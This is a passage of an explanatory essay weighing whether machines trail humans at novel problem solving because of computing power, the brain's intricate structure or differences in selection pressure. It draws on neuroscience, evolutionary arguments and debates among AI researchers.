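A more basic problem is that something can be hard to imitate without being useful. A network might need many units to predict every drop from a leaking tap, even though the tap doesn't solve any problems. Similarly, it would take many neurons to multiply eight-digit numbers as reliably as a calculator does, but that is no reason to think the calculator handles unfamiliar situations better than the brain does. ELSC leaves it to future research to determine which of a neuron's capabilities the brain uses.

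The same experiment also gives some support to the idea that the brain is better organised. When a real neuron learns, its synapses change. These correspond to the inputs of the imitating network, while the deeper layers represent the fixed behaviour of the dendrites. A cortex made of such neurons would differ from an ordinary deep network, in which training adjusts every layer. With fewer numbers to adjust and a useful set of fixed ones, it might learn from less data. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that engineers could look for the cortex's inductive bias in this arrangement. Testing this requires giving artificial networks dendrites and seeing whether they learn new tasks faster, because measuring how hard a neuron is to imitate can't settle it.

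### Wiring and cell types

Connections in the cortex often form loops, both within an area and from later areas back to earlier ones. These recurrent connections let a circuit keep information after the input ends and process the same input repeatedly. This could help someone facing a new problem hold a guess in mind while checking it.

While a language model computes a token, signals move only forwards through its layers. Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, says that an artificial neuron has no memory of recent inputs, and that ChatGPT has no activity between conversations, which makes it more like a brick than a brain. The point about memory is true of a single pass but misleading about a whole answer, because the model reads back every token it writes, so it can return to a problem thousands of times. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*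 describes transformers, the design behind most language models, as surprisingly powerful even though they lack internal dynamics and can't tell time. Stone doubted that a system that predicts words could solve problems in a general way, but his examples come from 2024 models, which long predate Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

The most detailed evidence about wiring comes from connectomes, maps of the neurons and synapses in a piece of brain. In April 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers had already recorded the activity of about 75,000 of these neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what each neuron responded to with its connections. Neurons that responded to similar things had more connections with one another than their positions alone would predict.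 Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, also connected selectively to particular types of cell.

So the wiring of the cortex is far from random, as we would expect if its organisation matters. But the consortium also trained a recurrent artificial network on a simple classification task, and the network's units developed much the same preference for connecting to units with similar responses. If ordinary training produces this pattern, finding it in a mouse doesn't identify anything that machines lack.

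The number of cell types is harder for training to reproduce, because developers fix the kinds of unit before training starts. Researchers who mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly in 2024 sorted its roughly 140,000 neurons into more than 8,000 types, an average of fewer than 20 neurons per type. But a large variety of cells isn't enough for general problem solving, since flies have that variety and are poor at solving problems in general.

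In mammals, much of the variety in cell types is also outside the region most involved in reasoning, which counts against using it to explain reasoning. Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind and now runs Convergent Research, cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. In that study, Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which deal largely with drives, reflexes and the state of the body. The cortex, which handles most complex thought, has a fairly consistent structure throughout.

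If the cortex has a consistent structure, that suggests its main contribution is a good learning method, repeated many times. Byrnes, who argued that a single graphics card could run a human-level system, holds roughly this view. Nobody has worked out the method, and existing theories disagree about what each of the cortex's six layers does. But the method could still be simple. If it turns out to fit on a few pages, machines will have been missing an idea rather than a large amount of structure.

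Some researchers are still looking for useful assumptions built into the brain's circuits. In *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Marblestone told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about an effort, based on the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's ideas, to build vision systems that assume from the start that objects have surfaces and can hide one another. If these systems need less training than ordinary ones, that will be good evidence that organisation matters, since the benefit would come from a better starting point instead of more operations.

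### A large stock of tools

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that general ability comes from having an unusually large number of mental tools and simple ways to combine them, even if no single tool is general. He draws an analogy to single-celled organisms, many of which make far more enzymes than they need in any one environment. The extra enzymes use up resources, but they make it easier for evolution to find new chemical pathways. Hanson compares this to a puzzle in which four logic gates are enough to do a job, but random changes easily produce new circuits only when there are sixteen. With the spare gates, many different circuits do the same job, so evolution can alter a circuit without stopping it from working.

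If the brain works like this, a person with a new problem can search for a combination of existing tools instead of learning a skill from nothing. Hanson thinks this would explain why people use less of the brain as they get better at a task, since the brain would drop connections it doesn't need. Hanson thinks it would also explain why people can often recover from brain damage, since another combination of tools can do the same work.

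We would also expect both observations if the cortex were a uniform learner that reorganises itself, so they are weak evidence for a toolbox. Hanson also thinks that human tools remain close to those of other primates, and that people pulled ahead once they could copy one another's behaviour reliably. If so, most of the difference between people and apes comes from cultural search through combinations of these tools. The tools also don't have to be present from birth. A language model learns to do thousands of different things, and may well acquire a large toolbox of its own. The proposal supports the brain's organisation as an explanation of the gap only if evolution had to build tools that training can't supply.

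### Learning without stopping

Brains and language models differ more obviously in how they learn. The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt* (2026), objects to calling synaptic strengths "parameters", because nobody sets them from outside and they keep changing as the brain works. Developers usually freeze a language model's parameters at the end of training. Anything the model learns afterwards exists only in its context, the text it can still read while it works.

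Continual learning is the ability to go on learning after training. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that AI researchers largely treat it as a problem of managing the context. Byrnes thinks this can't work for anything deep. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines a language model whose training data contain no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors. He predicts that if someone put linear algebra textbooks into the model's context, it would fail to answer hard questions that go beyond them.

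His reason is that each concept in linear algebra depends on earlier ones. A student can't follow the later chapters without knowing what a matrix is and how to multiply two of them. A language model has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier layers. If a chapter takes more successive steps to understand than there are layers, the model can't understand it in one pass. Writing notes doesn't solve this, Byrnes argues, because the notes are more text that the model has to understand from scratch on the next pass. A human student would also need weeks, but her brain would change as she read, so a sentence that meant nothing to her at first would be easy by the third week.

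A commenter replied that a model could learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers. Those layers would then represent a new concept quickly, and the stored results of reading the explanation would do the same job as changed parameters. The commenter agreed that existing models were bad at this, but thought that rewarding it in training could improve them. Byrnes doubts that any text could convey so much in one pass, and nobody had run the experiment when he wrote.

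With the Provider Adapter, Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people while its parameters stayed frozen, so learning something as small as a game doesn't require changing parameters. Byrnes could answer that the games only combine ideas the model already had from training, while even the basic concepts of linear algebra would be new to it. Both points seem partly right, and they leave open how much a system can achieve by recombining what it knows.

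If Byrnes is right, organisation matters more than hardware here. Adding layers would allow more successive steps, but probably not as many as weeks of study involve. However, the missing ability may not require anything as intricate as a brain. Another commenter pointed to a method, published by the Japanese company Sakana AI in February 2026, that trains a second network to convert a document directly into changes to a language model's parameters. Byrnes doesn't accept this as real continual learning. People at Anthropic have been more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

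### Planning with a model of the world

People can try out an action in their heads before they take it. In Byrnes's account, the brain learns a model of the world, uses it to predict where each possible action would lead, and keeps correcting the model as new information arrives. Someone who plays an unfamiliar game this way can reject a bad move without making it, and so needs less experience of the game.

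Marblestone suggested to Patel that the cortex's model might also be more flexible than a language model's. A language model learns to predict the next token, whereas an area of cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part. A player could then use the same knowledge to predict what a move would do or to find the move that would produce a desired result. Patel asked why developers couldn't get the same ability by training an ordinary network to fill in gaps anywhere in its input. Marblestone said this might be the way to do it, though some people think the brain uses a different learning method altogether.

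The evidence that planning helps is stronger than the evidence that the brain's way of planning does. Zeng and colleagues built a harness to make a language model plan, and they report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored far higher with it than in the official set-up. The model was the same in both cases, so the improvement seems to come from organisation, though the harness may also have used more computation. The harness is ordinary software with nothing like a dendrite or a cortical layer, so machines may need what the brain's structure achieves but be able to get it without copying that structure.

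### Inbuilt rewards

Marblestone's "personal hunch" is that AI researchers have neglected loss functions, the rules that determine what counts as an error in training. He doesn't think wiring is the main thing machines lack. Developers like simple loss functions, such as predicting the next token, but he thinks evolution may have built many different ones, which train different parts of the brain at different stages of development and so provide a curriculum.

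He draws on Byrnes's division of the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, can do little at birth and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by genes. It has simple senses of its own, controls inborn reactions, and sends signals that direct what the learning subsystem learns.

Byrnes has proposed a way for fixed circuits to reward or punish things that evolution never encountered, which Marblestone explains with the example of a spider. When something small and dark moves quickly towards a person's body, the steering subsystem makes the person flinch. Other neurons learn to predict the flinch a moment in advance from activity in the cortex. The cortex has learned a concept of spiders that becomes active whenever a spider is involved, so these neurons learn to respond to the concept. After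 that, hearing that there is a spider on one's back is enough to cause alarm, even in someone who has never been in that situation. Asterisk reports that Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors and thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them, each tied to a different inborn reaction.

Rewards like these could make people better at new problems. Children who enjoy play and exploration get years of practice with unfamiliar things before much depends on it. An inborn interest in faces and voices also leads them to people who can show them what to do. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman described a computational model of how an infant could build on such a start. In the model, the infant has an inborn detector for events in which one object makes another move. The mover is often a hand, so the infant can use these events to learn what hands look like. People tend to look towards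 their hands, so the infant can then learn to tell where someone is looking, which helps with imitation.

There is good evidence that animals have specialised and complex rewards. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, each sending signals to a different part of the fly's learning centre. In a young songbird, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird remembers from its tutor. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these responses. So the reward depends on something the bird has learned and on its social situation.

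None of this shows that rewards produce general ability. Squirrels also have built-in rewards, which in Marblestone's account teach them to bury nuts. The variety of cell types in the hypothalamus fits his proposal, but the hypothalamus also regulates hunger, temperature and hormones, and the variety may serve those functions instead. If he is right, though, more hardware might not be enough, because a larger network with the same simple objective would still learn the wrong things.

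It also makes intricacy harder to separate from selection pressure. The inbuilt rewards are part of the brain's structure, which evolution had to build, but they are also the training objective for the part of the brain that learns. A developer could copy them by writing new reward functions for an existing network, without changing its units or wiring. New reward functions are also the obvious remedy if machines lag behind people because developers have trained them for the wrong thing.

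## The case that selection pressure explains the gap

Brains and trained networks both result from a search that favoured some systems over others. "Selection pressure" can refer to three properties of that search. The first is what it rewards: training that rewards only chess wins will improve a program's chess and little else. The second is how varied the tasks are, because a few tricks may do as well as general ability if the tasks are similar. The third is how long the search runs, since a short one may end before it finds anything general.

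Machine training may use the wrong rewards, offer too little variety or be too short, and each problem calls for a different remedy. A developer can change the reward by rewriting a scoring rule, but adding variety means building many new tasks, and longer training takes more computation. The selection-pressure explanation is separate from the computing-power one only when it concerns rewards or variety, because the two are hard to tell apart if machines lag only from too little training.

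### Easy paths and hard paths

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that the right training environment, meaning everything a system learns from, including its tasks, data and feedback, may be hard to find. He describes the problem in terms of a loss landscape.

The loss is a number that measures how badly a network does on its training tasks. Imagine a network with only two parameters. Each pair of values is a point on a map, and the loss at that point is the height of the ground, so the best networks lie at the bottom of the deepest valleys. Training starts at a random point and repeatedly takes a short step downhill:

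new parameters = old parameters − step size × slope

This rule uses only the slope at the current point. Training can therefore get stuck in a shallow valley, called a local minimum, even if a much deeper one lies over the next ridge. A real network has billions of parameters instead of two, but the rule is the same. The environment determines the shape of the ground, because the same parameters produce different errors on different tasks.

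If a network is large enough, some settings of its weights would make it generally intelligent. Ngo asks how much lower the loss is at these settings than at others, and whether the loss usually falls along the way to them. On the easy-paths hypothesis, general systems do far better than narrow ones in many environments, and training can reach them by reducing the loss step by step. On the hard-paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among complicated ones made up of many tasks. Even if general ability gave the lowest loss, training could miss it because narrow skills reduce the loss faster at each step.

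Addition is an example. There are 100 × 100, or 10,000, ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. A large network could memorise them all and reach zero loss without learning how to carry a digit, but it would fail on bigger numbers. A network that had learned the method would also reach zero loss, so selecting for low loss would not favour it. With numbers up to 999 there are a million sums, which makes memorising much harder while the method stays the same. Ngo made a similar point about general ability to the podcaster Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Memorised rules of thumb can be enough in a narrow domain, but not when tasks vary widely, data are scarce or the work goes on for weeks.

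The argument assumes that developers use training methods like today's and designs with few built-in assumptions about the task. A perfect search would find the best solution however hard it was to reach, and a design with a strong inductive bias towards reasoning might start close to it. So even if the best solutions are usually hard to reach, more computation or a more brain-like design could still help.

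### What games and human ancestors show

Ngo's main evidence is the history of AI. Researchers once expected that a program would need something like general intelligence to beat the best chess players. It didn't, and neither did the programs that beat the best players of the board game Go and of StarCraft, a computer war game. Each winning system was useless at anything else. Ngo argues that this is because neural networks become very good at exactly what the feedback rewards, and large ones can memorise even random feedback. Developers can measure the loss only on tasks they have, and have no principled way to reward success on very different, unseen tasks.

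This is good evidence that a hard game isn't enough, but weaker evidence that suitable environments are rare. All three games have fixed rules and a single goal, so we can learn little from them about training on thousands of different tasks. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied mostly on search and on rules that people had written, so it isn't evidence about training.

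One objection to Ngo is that evolution produced general intelligence without anyone designing the environment. He answers that this is subject to an observation selection effect, since only creatures whose environment was suitable could raise this objection. He also lists ten conditions that may have helped human ancestors become intelligent: large groups, coordinated hunting, extra calories from cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching, noticing when someone broke the group's norms, sexual selection, nimble fingers, a flexible voice and sharp senses.

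How much this list matters depends on how many of the conditions were necessary. Suppose each one independently holds for half of all species. If general intelligence needs all ten, only one species in 1,024 qualifies, but if any three are enough, about 95% do. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and Ngo admits that our understanding of human evolution is very incomplete.

### A human-sized brain for every animal

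Ngo proposes a thought experiment to separate the number of neurons in a brain from the conditions in which it evolves. An animal species gets as many neurons as humans have, while its brain stays the same size and weight and needs no energy. The animal's body can't change, but the design and contents of its brain can evolve. Ngo asks how many such species would become generally intelligent within a hundred million years if they never met humans.

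Ngo expects that nearly every species would gain narrow skills suited to its surroundings, but that most would never do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Solitary animals would benefit little from better communication, and many others lack the limbs for complex tools. Some species might quickly learn to exploit other animals so well that further intelligence brought no advantage.

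If computing power alone explains general ability, most species should soon succeed, because they already have the neurons. Lifespan complicates this prediction, since Cannell's formula counts computation throughout learning. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a mouse living two years would perform about 6×10²² FLOP, a fifteenth of what a person performs by the age of 30. A defender of the formula would therefore expect elephants, which live much longer, to do better than mice.

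If intricacy explains the gap, extra neurons aren't enough, and only species whose brains evolve the right structure should succeed. If selection pressure explains it, success should depend on how the animals live. A species that gains from teaching and tool use might succeed, while a solitary one that started with an equally good brain would not. These predictions are hard to tell apart here because the brain's structure can evolve, so a way of life that rewards general ability would also favour whatever structure produces it.

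Nobody can run this experiment, so Ngo's expectation is an intuition, though a reasonable one. His standard for success is also very demanding, since no human did advanced mathematics for most of the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed. By that standard, an observer 50,000 years ago might have counted humans as failures, although they were probably as good as we are at solving unfamiliar problems.

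Developers have an advantage over evolution because they can design an environment. Ngo accepted that a machine trained on text doesn't have to invent language. He was less hopeful about tool use, because even the best video games simulated objects too crudely for flexible handling. He also thought a machine might need thousands or millions of example theories before it learned to reason scientifically instead of repeating known results.

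### Wrong environment or wrong design?

One commenter on Ngo's post objected that a lack of environments wasn't holding research back. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good simulator, and researchers already had more Atari games than any single program could master. GPT-3's developers hadn't trained it on all the text they had collected. If so, researchers needed more computing power and better methods.

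Ngo replied that having plenty of unsolved tasks doesn't mean they are the right ones. He conceded that environments probably weren't a bottleneck yet, but his argument was mainly about the coming decades. In his thought experiment, researchers suddenly have algorithms ten years ahead of their time and 10,000 times as much computation. If they still wouldn't know what to train on, environments would become the obstacle.

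Byrnes thought that GPT-3 had the wrong architecture, not the wrong environment. He argued that language was hard to evolve because speaking and listening are each useless without the other, which might be why human intelligence took so long to evolve. A machine trained on text avoids this problem, and GPT-3 had already picked up many human-like concepts that way. Byrnes expected that someone would eventually train a better architecture on the same text and get an AGI.

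Ngo added the point about language to his post but didn't accept the conclusion. He and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who joined the discussion, saw reasoning as a property of the trained model more than of its design. If a network could predict text well without learning to reason, perhaps predicting text didn't require much reasoning. A different design trained on the same task might also not learn to reason. Shah allowed that text prediction might be enough with modest improvements to the design, but he doubted it.

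Still, both men treated GPT-3 as evidence against hard paths. Shah wrote that it showed quite a lot of generality, so designing an environment might not be very hard, and he shortened his forecast of when AGI would arrive. Ngo agreed that the environment seemed to matter less than he had thought. In a 2022 conversation with Filan, he argued that networks might eventually use as much computation as all of human history, and that anyone who expected them to still be much worse than brains by then would need a specific reason.

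### The record since GPT-3

Later language models have weakened the hard-paths hypothesis further. Grok 4's training took about 1,700 times as much computation as GPT-3's. Developers knew how to use much of the increase, training models to predict more text and then rewarding them for completing tasks. They didn't have to recreate the conditions of human evolution, and by September 2026 Astra could learn unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people needed.

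Text is an unusual training environment because the people who wrote it had already evolved general ability and built up thousands of years of culture. Predicting the next line of a proof takes different knowledge from predicting the next line of a quarrel, so the simple objective of predicting text covers an enormous variety of tasks. The success of language models is therefore good evidence of an easy path to general ability for machines that start with human culture, but hardly any evidence about animals or about machines that would have to learn everything in a simulated world without people.

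Byrnes's diagnosis of GPT-3 looks weaker than it did in 2020. Most language models are still transformers, like GPT-3, and changes in training probably account for much of the recent improvement on ARC-AGI-3. But he could still be right that a better design would learn more from the same text, because nobody has built the one he had in mind.

A milder form of the hard-paths hypothesis may also be true. Developers now put great effort into practice tasks and examples of how experts reason. If models need these for every new field, they are becoming capable one field at a time, and training on text hasn't given them a fully general ability. The best models' abilities are uneven, which fits this view.

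People still disagree about how much improving the environments would help. Some expected better environments to speed up reinforcement learning (training by reward) enough to push AI progress above its existing trend. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, an essay from September 2025, mostly dismisses that argument. But even if progress stays on trend, environments could matter a great deal, because their steady improvement may help sustain the trend.

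### Why chimpanzees don't build technology

Another argument for selection pressure comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two lines split only a few million years ago, and their brains are similar, yet only humans develop science and advanced technology. According to the wiki page *Changing selection pressures argument*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an explanation in 2018, which Ngo later named. Christiano argued that evolution had never been selecting chimpanzees mainly for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so fairly simple changes might have made them much better at these things.

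Evolution could fail to produce such changes because selection doesn't act on future benefits. Knowledge that builds up over many generations is very valuable to a group, but an individual who passes it on gains very little. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo's 2020 assessment of the argument, adds that language requires both a speaker and a listener who trusts what the speaker says.

In the discussion of that post, Shah compared evolution to a student who learns physics for years and then picks up abstract algebra quickly. Someone who tested only the student's algebra would see a sudden leap, because the student hadn't been trying to learn algebra before. If human abilities appeared in the same way, a modest change in what a search process selects for could produce a large change in the abilities of what it creates. That would support the selection-pressure explanation.

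In 2021 Ngo suggested that the changes might have been a bigger brain than a chimpanzee's, a much richer culture to grow up in, and small adaptations in motivation and attention, such as an infant's interest in speech and imitation. He thought that chimpanzees with those small adaptations and a human upbringing could do a range of jobs, mostly manual ones. This is a guess, and the comparison can't isolate selection pressure, because the human brain also grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

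*Continuing the takeoffs debate* considers three reasons why other species have so little culture. Ngo put 45% on the possibility that evolution hadn't directly selected for it, and 15% on the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for animals without better general and social skills. He put the remaining 40% on culture not being very useful until those other skills are good enough. The last possibility has some mathematical support. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and that the chain ends at the first failure. The expected number of individuals who ever have the skill, counting its inventor, is

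1 / (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.9 this is 10, and with *p* = 0.95 it is 20. A slightly better memory could therefore double how long a skill lasts, and culture could suddenly become worthwhile without any change in the animals' way of life. A commenter pointed out that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the benefit across all skills might grow more smoothly. Ngo also doubted that a lack of individual benefit would stop culture from evolving, since many animals help their relatives even when it leaves them somewhat worse off.

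Ngo and Shah disagree about what would happen if people bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Shah expects steady improvement because the breeders would reward early signs of intelligence and culture, while Ngo leans slightly towards another sudden jump. Steady improvement would favour Christiano's explanation, but the experiment would take far too long to run.

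The best objection to Christiano came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long debated these questions with him. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that evolution hadn't selected humans for advanced technology either. It selected them for tasks such as chipping stone axes, carrying water and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear power plants. This seems right, so a reward for technology can't explain general problem solving in humans. Some older reward must have produced an ability that carried over to new problems.

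Learning from other people is a plausible candidate because it is useful for almost anything. Culture would also help explain why human achievements grew so fast. Pope emphasises in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, whereas people can build on what earlier generations learned. But the order of causes is uncertain. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe a family of theories in which individual humans became more intelligent first, and complex culture followed mainly from that. If those theories are correct, culture does not explain the original increase in intelligence.

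### Whether machines need an equivalent of evolution

The philosopher Oisin Deery (2020) argues in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines* that a species' survival needs shape its intelligence more fundamentally than anything else does, and are the proper measure of it. Evolution hasn't shaped AI systems in this way, so developers would have to provide a suitable equivalent, either by representing it explicitly in the system or by replicating it. Deery thinks it is unclear how to do this with hand-written rules, deep learning or a combination. He concludes that we can't currently build machines that are intelligent in anything like the way an evolved species is.

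Training is already a guided kind of selection. *The selfish machine*, an essay on how far AI systems evolve like living things, compares training to the domestication of animals. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, so their goals replace some of the pressures of life in the wild. Deery would need to explain why selection for survival can produce general ability when selection by people can't.

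*AI-GAs* (2019) proposes a closer equivalent to evolution, an algorithm that would produce general AI automatically. It would learn the system's architecture and learning algorithm, and generate the training environments. The proposal shows that an artificial counterpart is conceivable, but not that it would work at an affordable cost. By then, researchers had begun work on learning the architecture and the algorithm but had done little on generating environments, which matters most to Ngo's argument.

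The ARC-AGI-3 results are a more direct problem for Deery, if he means his claim to explain the gap. Astra has no survival needs, yet it worked out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. Deery could reply that this isn't the kind of intelligence animals have. That may be true, but then his conclusion is about the nature of machine intelligence and doesn't imply that machines must be bad at new problems.

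His argument is stronger where nobody has decided what counts as success. An animal's needs give it goals wherever it goes. The games hide their goals from the player, but a designer still chose them, and a system that can discover such goals might have no basis for choosing what to do when nobody has set one.

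## Whether intricacy is a cause of general ability or a by-product of evolution

Selection may have favoured ancestors who coped with unfamiliar problems, changing how brains develop and giving them a structure that lets them solve problems well. If that is the whole story, the intricacy and selection-pressure explanations don't compete, because they describe different stages of the same causal process.

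Inherited brain structure itself needs explaining. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) notes that no animal starts life with a randomly connected brain, but accepts that this may only move the problem from development to evolution. Evolution didn't have to solve it, since brainless organisms still make up most of the world's biomass.

### When the explanations compete

An exact copy of an adult brain would presumably solve problems as well as the original, even though the copy itself never underwent selection. Past selection affects what a brain can do now only through the structure that selection produced. Both sides can therefore agree that some structure matters but disagree about whether it has to resemble a brain's.

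Suppose engineers give a network the brain's cell types, loops and learning rules, then train it on ordinary tasks that don't reward general ability. If it handled new problems as well as a person does, its structure would explain that, and selection would matter only because it produced that structure in brains. If a plain network did just as well after training on tasks varied enough to reward general ability, brain-like structure would be unnecessary. If both networks failed, general ability might require both the structure and the rewards.

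Nobody has done the engineer's experiment for general ability, but there is a small precedent in vision. Convolutional networks apply the same learned filters to every part of a picture, a design partly inspired by the visual cortex. They greatly improved computer vision without repeating the evolution of eyes. In *A critique of pure learning*, Anthony Zador (2019) suggests that many more such constraints may remain to be found. Language models such as Astra come closer to the developers' experiment, since they combine a plain, repetitive design with very varied training. However, humans wrote their training text, which may have passed on some of what the brain's structure contributes.

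Zador thinks that general intelligence is really a specialised set of human abilities, and that only a machine built like a brain could match them. He compares this to flight, where a plane is faster and goes higher than a bird but can't dive for a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. He may be right about matching every human ability, but solving unfamiliar problems is a narrower demand. He also claimed in his essay that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old's language and reasoning, which is no longer true.

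Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, argues that machines need the functions evolution selected for, not the brain's neural design. He lists six operations that any system must perform to keep itself going, such as judging whether something is good or bad for it, telling itself apart from its surroundings and adjusting to experience. He drew up his first list of candidates by asking whether an amoeba could do each one. The six are therefore a poor explanation of the gap, because abilities that people share with amoebas can't explain why people are better than amoebas at new problems. Page presents the theory as a working hypothesis that still needs testing.

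### Birds and aircraft engines

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that the brain's complexity is not a sign that human-level AI will be hard to build. He imagines a sceptic in the late 1800s who points out that birds flap while flying machines use propellers, and that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or how they steer. The sceptic adds that anatomical drawings may leave out tiny air currents among the feathers, and that evolution needed billions of generations to get all this right. Most of these points were true, and people built planes anyway.

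Kokotajlo guessed that the main obstacle to powered flight had been the power-to-weight ratio of engines. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for historical engines. The figures showed that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the plane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

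He suggests that the equivalent quantities for AI are the size of a network and how long it trains. He compares increasing them to giving an aircraft a stronger engine, which allows cruder designs to fly and so makes it easier for inventors to find one that works. He doesn't claim that enlarging a bad design will make it work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine wouldn't have flown even with an engine 100 times as powerful.

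Kokotajlo calls the comparison weak evidence and wants to know whether flight was a typical case. It may not have been. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level problem solving evolved only once, so flight may be easier to achieve. Knowing the key quantities also doesn't always bring quick success. Physicists have known for decades how hot and dense a fusion fuel must be, and for how long, but fusion power stations have proved very hard to build.

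### Why the brain would be intricate anyway

Kokotajlo's main argument doesn't depend on the history of flight. Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, could do everything a person can. He argues that the human brain would still look just as it does, for five reasons:

1. Evolved things are generally complicated and hard to understand, even when a simple design would be good enough for human purposes. People built planes before they understood much about birds, and the theory of flapping flight is still incomplete.
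2. A brain ten times bigger would use ten times the energy, make its owner less mobile and be very hard to give birth to. Clever circuits that achieve the same thing in a smaller brain are a better bargain.
3. Experience is costly too. An animal with a childhood ten times as long would have many more chances to be eaten or have an accident before it grew up, so it does better with some behaviour already in place.
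4. Clever design costs evolution almost nothing extra. Millions of individuals live and die over millions of generations in any case, and selection among them searches through possible designs as it goes.
5. A brain with no instincts might be highly capable and still leave no descendants, because nothing would direct it towards reproduction. Perhaps most of the brain's complexity serves to point its abilities in that direction.

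Intricacy that only directs an animal towards food and mates is a by-product of evolution rather than a cause of general ability, although inbuilt rewards of the kind Marblestone describes could also help the animal learn. But if the arguments about large brains and long childhoods are right, intricacy contributes to general ability by letting a small brain with little experience do what would otherwise take a bigger brain and more experience.

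In Kokotajlo's example, a simple network needs to be ten times larger than an intricate brain and train for ten times as long to match it, which takes 100 times the computation. A simple machine would therefore do worse than a brain that used the same computation. Intricacy would explain part of the gap, even though more computing power could eventually close it. By Carlsmith's best guess, Grok 4's training used more computation than 100 human lifetimes, but this doesn't test the example, which calls for a network ten times the size of the brain.

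### What complexity is evidence for

Probabilities make it easier to see what the argument establishes. Let *N* be the claim that general ability needs something like the brain's intricacy, and let *C* be the observation that the brain is intricate. Bayes' rule gives the odds on *N* after the observation:

odds after = odds before × P(*C* if *N* is true) / P(*C* if *N* is false)

Suppose someone starts with even odds on *N* and is certain that the brain would be intricate if *N* were true. If she also thinks evolution would produce an intricate brain 95% of the time when a simple one would do, the ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Learning that the brain is intricate should then raise her confidence in *N* only from 50% to 51%. If she thinks evolution would do so just 20% of the time, the ratio is 5, and her confidence should rise to 83%. Together, Kokotajlo's five reasons make a convincing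 case for a number near 95%.

The five reasons do less to weaken evidence about a particular mechanism. Suppose researchers add artificial dendrites to a network, keep its training and computation the same, and find that it learns new tasks from far fewer examples. Perhaps this result has an 80% chance if dendrites help with learning and a 10% chance if they don't. The result is then 8 times as likely if dendrites help, which would raise the probability that they do from 50% to 89%. None of the five reasons would lead us to expect that result if the dendrites didn't help.

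Loss of ability after damage to a living brain would be weaker evidence that general ability requires intricacy. A bird can't fly without its feathers, but planes don't have any. The parts of a brain evolved together, so losing one may ruin the brain's performance even if another design could work without that part.

Kokotajlo accepts that a property of the brain can be a reason to expect human-level AI to take a long time, but only if the property is probably necessary and researchers are unlikely to find it soon after they have big enough networks and enough training time. For data efficiency, his example, it isn't enough to show that people learn from less data than machines and would be severely disabled if they didn't. Planes work even though a bird that used energy as wastefully would probably die.

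A better argument concerns jobs such as running a company or leading an army, where a slow learner would make serious mistakes and its knowledge would be out of date by the time it had enough experience. On this argument, larger networks do learn from less data, but the trend is too slow for a few orders of magnitude more computation to bring them to human efficiency. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but didn't accept it. He hadn't checked its claims, and he suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that planes needed a bird's energy efficiency. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support his caution, at least if we count only experience with the new games.

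His conditions are better suited to forecasting than to explaining the present gap. The absence of a brain mechanism could explain why machines need more computation or data, even if the mechanism would be easy to add and machines could eventually manage without it.

### What fits in a genome

Selection could build the brain's structure only by changing the genome, and the genome is small. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can be one of four kinds, so it takes two bits to record each one:

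3×10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6×10⁹ bits

Naming one of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A list of the neuron at the receiving end of every synapse would therefore need

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7×10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without the strength of each connection. Zador calls the mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The roundworm *C. elegans* doesn't have this bottleneck, because a table showing which of its 302 neurons connect to which takes 302² (about 91,000) bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million.

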